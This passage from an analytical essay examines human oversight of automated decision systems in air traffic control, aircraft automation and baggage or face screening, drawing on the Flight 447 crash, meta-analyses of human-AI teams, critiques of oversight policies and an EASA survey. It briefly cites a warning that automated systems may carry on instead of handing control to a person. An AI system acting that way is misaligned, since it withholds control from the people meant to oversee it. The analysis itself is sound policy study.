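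Less than five months later, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, recounts how one of the pilots raised the nose and the aircraft stalled. The pilots needed to lower the nose to recover, but it rose so far that the computer rejected the readings and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

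Two emergencies cannot show whether people or machines handle surprises better. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on Flight 447's model, so the icing was not a complete surprise. For issuing clearances, the pilots' claim still looks sound, because the better of the two British test agents failed on safety even in a fictional sector.

But the claim supports only giving people the unforeseen cases, which is less than the pilots' bodies want, because most bags, faces and flights are ordinary. Someone also has to notice which cases are unusual. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), warns that automated systems often cannot judge their own limits and may carry on instead of handing over to a person. This is the best reason to have a person watch the routine cases too, provided they can stay alert.

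### When a person's final say lowers accuracy

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the analysis comes close to testing a rule that a person always makes the final decision.

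The human-AI combinations beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the scores in an experiment vary, but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The second result depended heavily on which was more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the combination outperformed them by 0.46, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

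One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person deciding with AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task, unlike those who are bad at it, also know when to distrust the software. The hotel-review readers improved a great deal with AI advice, but would have done even better by accepting every answer the AI gave.

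The baggage screeners in the Swiss experiment were good at finding guns and knives but dismissed many correct explosives alarms. Giving screeners the final decision therefore makes sense for knives but does harm with explosives.

The same researchers found a similar overall pattern for generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). Across 171 results that included the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Generative AI is also quite different from a baggage scanner or a conflict detector.

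Both analyses are weakest on unforeseen events and the severity of errors, where the pilots' argument is strongest. Experiments like these need tasks with known answers, so they can include few unforeseen events, and average accuracy treats all errors alike. Suppose a controller needlessly rejects 100 good headings, causing a one-minute delay each time, and also rejects one that would have led to a collision. The controller was wrong 100 times out of 101, but the power to override was still well worth having because it prevented the collision.

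### Rules that assume the overseer succeeds

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some leave the final decision to a person's discretion, and others require "meaningful" oversight by someone who understands the system, can override it and weighs other evidence. Green argues that most research contradicts their shared assumption that people can reliably correct an algorithm. Police in London, for example, judged a live face-recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they actually were.

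According to Green, such rules fail to help and also do harm. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will supposedly catch its errors, and when that person misses one, they take the blame. The agency and the supplier can say the software outperforms people, then point to the human check when someone questions the software.

Green's evidence comes largely from courts, police and laboratory studies, and he acknowledges one evaluation in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Europe's passenger-data reviewers discard about four in five automated matches, so they are not simply approving what they receive. Green's remedy also doesn't fit every system. He would improve or abandon any algorithm that people wouldn't trust without frequent overrides. That is sensible for a tool that advises judges on sentences, but baggage scanners need frequent overrides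 because bombs are so rare that nearly all alarms are false. An officer who overrides an alarm after opening the bag also has better evidence than the scan provided. Green's warning applies more to an officer who glances at a face after the software has reported a match.

Formal authority is also of little use to someone who does not understand the system. The pilots of the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019 were legally in command, but they had difficulty overriding software that pushed the nose down. EDPS attributes this difficulty to poor transparency and inadequate training.

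### Who answers for a mistake

Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes a person who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the impact.

American law makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and that wording hasn't changed in decades, even though autopilots now do much of the flying. Elish points out that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially be said to have failed.

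Courts can look beyond the pilots' actions to the circumstances that shaped them. On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over Flight 447 and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). A lower court had acquitted both companies in 2023. The appeal court's presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted.

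The ruling is not final, because both companies plan to appeal, according to dpa-AFX's *French Court Rules Air France And Airbus Guilty In 2009 Plane Crash* (2026). It came almost 17 years after the crash, and the two fines of €225,000 each, the legal maximum, total less than €2,000 per person killed. So a court can hold an organisation accountable without blaming the person at the controls, but the process may be slow and the penalty small.

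Elish accepts that people have to answer for accidents, since machines cannot answer to society. She objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and seldom the designer's. Accountability therefore requires people who can be made to explain and correct what happened, but they need not have decided the individual case. A traveller stopped because of a false match needs an official with the power to put it right, whether a person or a machine made the match.

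Aviation's "just culture" rules separate honest mistakes from recklessness, so that staff will report errors and others can learn from them. The EU's Regulation 376/2014 defines a just culture as one that does not punish front-line staff for actions or decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The regulation leaves national criminal law in place, so a prosecutor may still bring charges.

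Software that gives advice makes honest mistakes harder to judge. Suppose one controller accepts a bad heading from the software, while another rejects a good one and chooses a worse heading. Both may have acted reasonably on what they knew, but the log shows that the second overrode good advice. If managers treat that controller more harshly, the others will learn to accept whatever the software suggests. EDPS similarly warns that operators may be afraid to override a system in case it later proves correct. A just culture has to protect controllers who reasonably reject the software's advice as well as those who reasonably accept it.

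ECA and IFALPA want investigators to be able to reconstruct exactly what a system showed its user, but oppose the use of operational data in criminal or administrative proceedings against individuals. Safety investigators could have the records without passing them to prosecutors. But a complete ban on using the records in proceedings would also protect people who were reckless, whom just culture does not cover. Checkpoints need the same distinction between a screener who wrongly dismisses an alarm after thousands of false ones and a screener who clears bags without looking.

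### What aviation professionals would accept

There is little evidence on public acceptance, and the most relevant survey, by EASA, covered aviation professionals rather than the public. *Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports the answers of 231 professionals who work with AI or are affected by it. The survey ran for three weeks, ending in January 2024. Respondents rated their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7 in eight hypothetical scenarios.

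The overall average of the three ratings was 4.4, slightly above the midpoint of 4. EASA (2025) presented this figure as acceptance, but acceptance alone averaged 4.34. EASA also said about two-thirds of respondents had rejected at least one scenario, but the count was 171 of 231, or 74%.

With eight chances to object, 74% is less hostile than it sounds. If every respondent had rejected each scenario independently with a probability of 15.5%, the share rejecting at least one would have been:

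1 − (1 − 0.155)^8 ≈ 0.74

People who objected to one scenario were probably more likely to object to others, so the average rejection rate for a scenario was probably higher than 15.5%, but it could still have been well below half.

Respondents were least comfortable with software replacing them in air traffic control, at 3.62. They expected to lose their skills and then be unable to take over after a failure. But for a system that could break off a landing by itself, acceptance averaged 4.27. That is lukewarm, but it doesn't suggest that professionals insist on a human decision in every case. They also didn't think that accountability belongs mainly to the end user, who received 6% on that question, compared with 39% for the organisation that deploys the system.

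The sample leans towards people who know the technology. About three-quarters worked directly with AI systems, and EASA recruited partly through its own AI community. Passengers may be more nervous, or may not care whether a person assigned their aircraft's altitude. They already fly with crews who must obey TCAS, but few have heard of it, so their willingness to fly is weak evidence that they consent to this. Duffy's answer suggests that politicians, at least, believe voters want a person in charge. EASA planned a second survey for the general public.

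### Other ways to divide authority

An organisation could divide authority between people and software by type of case, let software act unless a person vetoes it, or have people review samples and appeals. The table compares these arrangements on judgement (whether a person handles unforeseen cases), opportunity (whether that person has the time and means to act) and accountability (whether someone answers for the result).

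| Arrangement | What it satisfies in air traffic control | What it satisfies in screening |
|---|---|---|
| Authority divided by type of case | Opportunity and accountability, with judgement only if unusual flights reach the controller | Judgement, opportunity and accountability |
| Automatic action with a human veto | All three for slow, reversible tasks, but not for urgent conflicts | All three for bags, but little opportunity at busy face-matching gates |
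| Human review of samples and appeals | Accountability, and judgement about later flights | Accountability, and judgement after the event |

The public acceptance entry in every row is a guess. Acceptance is probably highest for baggage screening, where a person still opens the suspicious bags, and lowest for radar control, judging by the professionals' discomfort.

Dividing authority by type of case would give software the simple flights, as Maastricht has proposed, and leave the rest to controllers, who would keep practising their skills. But a simple flight can become complicated, for example when a passenger has a heart attack and the captain wants to divert. The division is more stable at a checkpoint, where every explosives alarm could lead to a search while screeners decided about everything else in the image. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2026 analysis that experiments with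 some division of labour had better results, though other features of those experiments may explain the difference. Only three experiments in their 2024 analysis had assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance.

The safety of a human veto depends on what happens when nobody uses it. If a baggage lane sends a doubtful bag to be searched unless an officer objects, an inattentive officer causes only a short delay. Holding an aircraft at the gate by default is similarly harmless. But in the air, the default may be a turn towards other traffic or no turn at all, and the controller may have too little time to object. At a face-matching gate that opens by default, an inattentive officer lets an impostor through. A veto could also easily create a "moral crumple zone", where a person is blamed for the system's mistake because they had the recorded power to stop it. Aviation is unlikely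 to adopt vetoes widely soon. In Halldale, Andrew Mitchell of the flight school FTE Jerez says EASA expects no approvals before 2035 for systems at Level 2 or Level 3A, where a person can override the software's decisions.

Sampling works best for common errors. If a face-matching gate wrongly rejects 1% of travellers, a reviewer can soon collect enough cases to compare groups. In the example of a million bags with one missed threat, however, reviewing a random 1% of the bags that raised no alarm would have only a 1% chance of including the missed threat, so the airport would also need to plant test threats. In air traffic control, reviewing the previous day's clearances can reveal a fault that would endanger later flights, but it comes too late to help an aircraft already in trouble.

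An appeal can help a traveller on a watchlist or an airline whose flights the software keeps delaying. Green objects that appeals put the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to appeal. Appeals also don't uncover cases where a system has wrongly cleared someone.

Under any of these arrangements, people still make important decisions earlier, when they set an alarm threshold or define what counts as a simple flight. Green would concentrate oversight at this stage. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that the proposed human checks work, and obtain approval after public review. That evidence could come from covert tests of baggage screening with and without the screener's power to dismiss alarms, and from simulator sessions in which radar control software makes errors without warning. Reviewers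 with security clearance could examine any TSA results too sensitive to publish.
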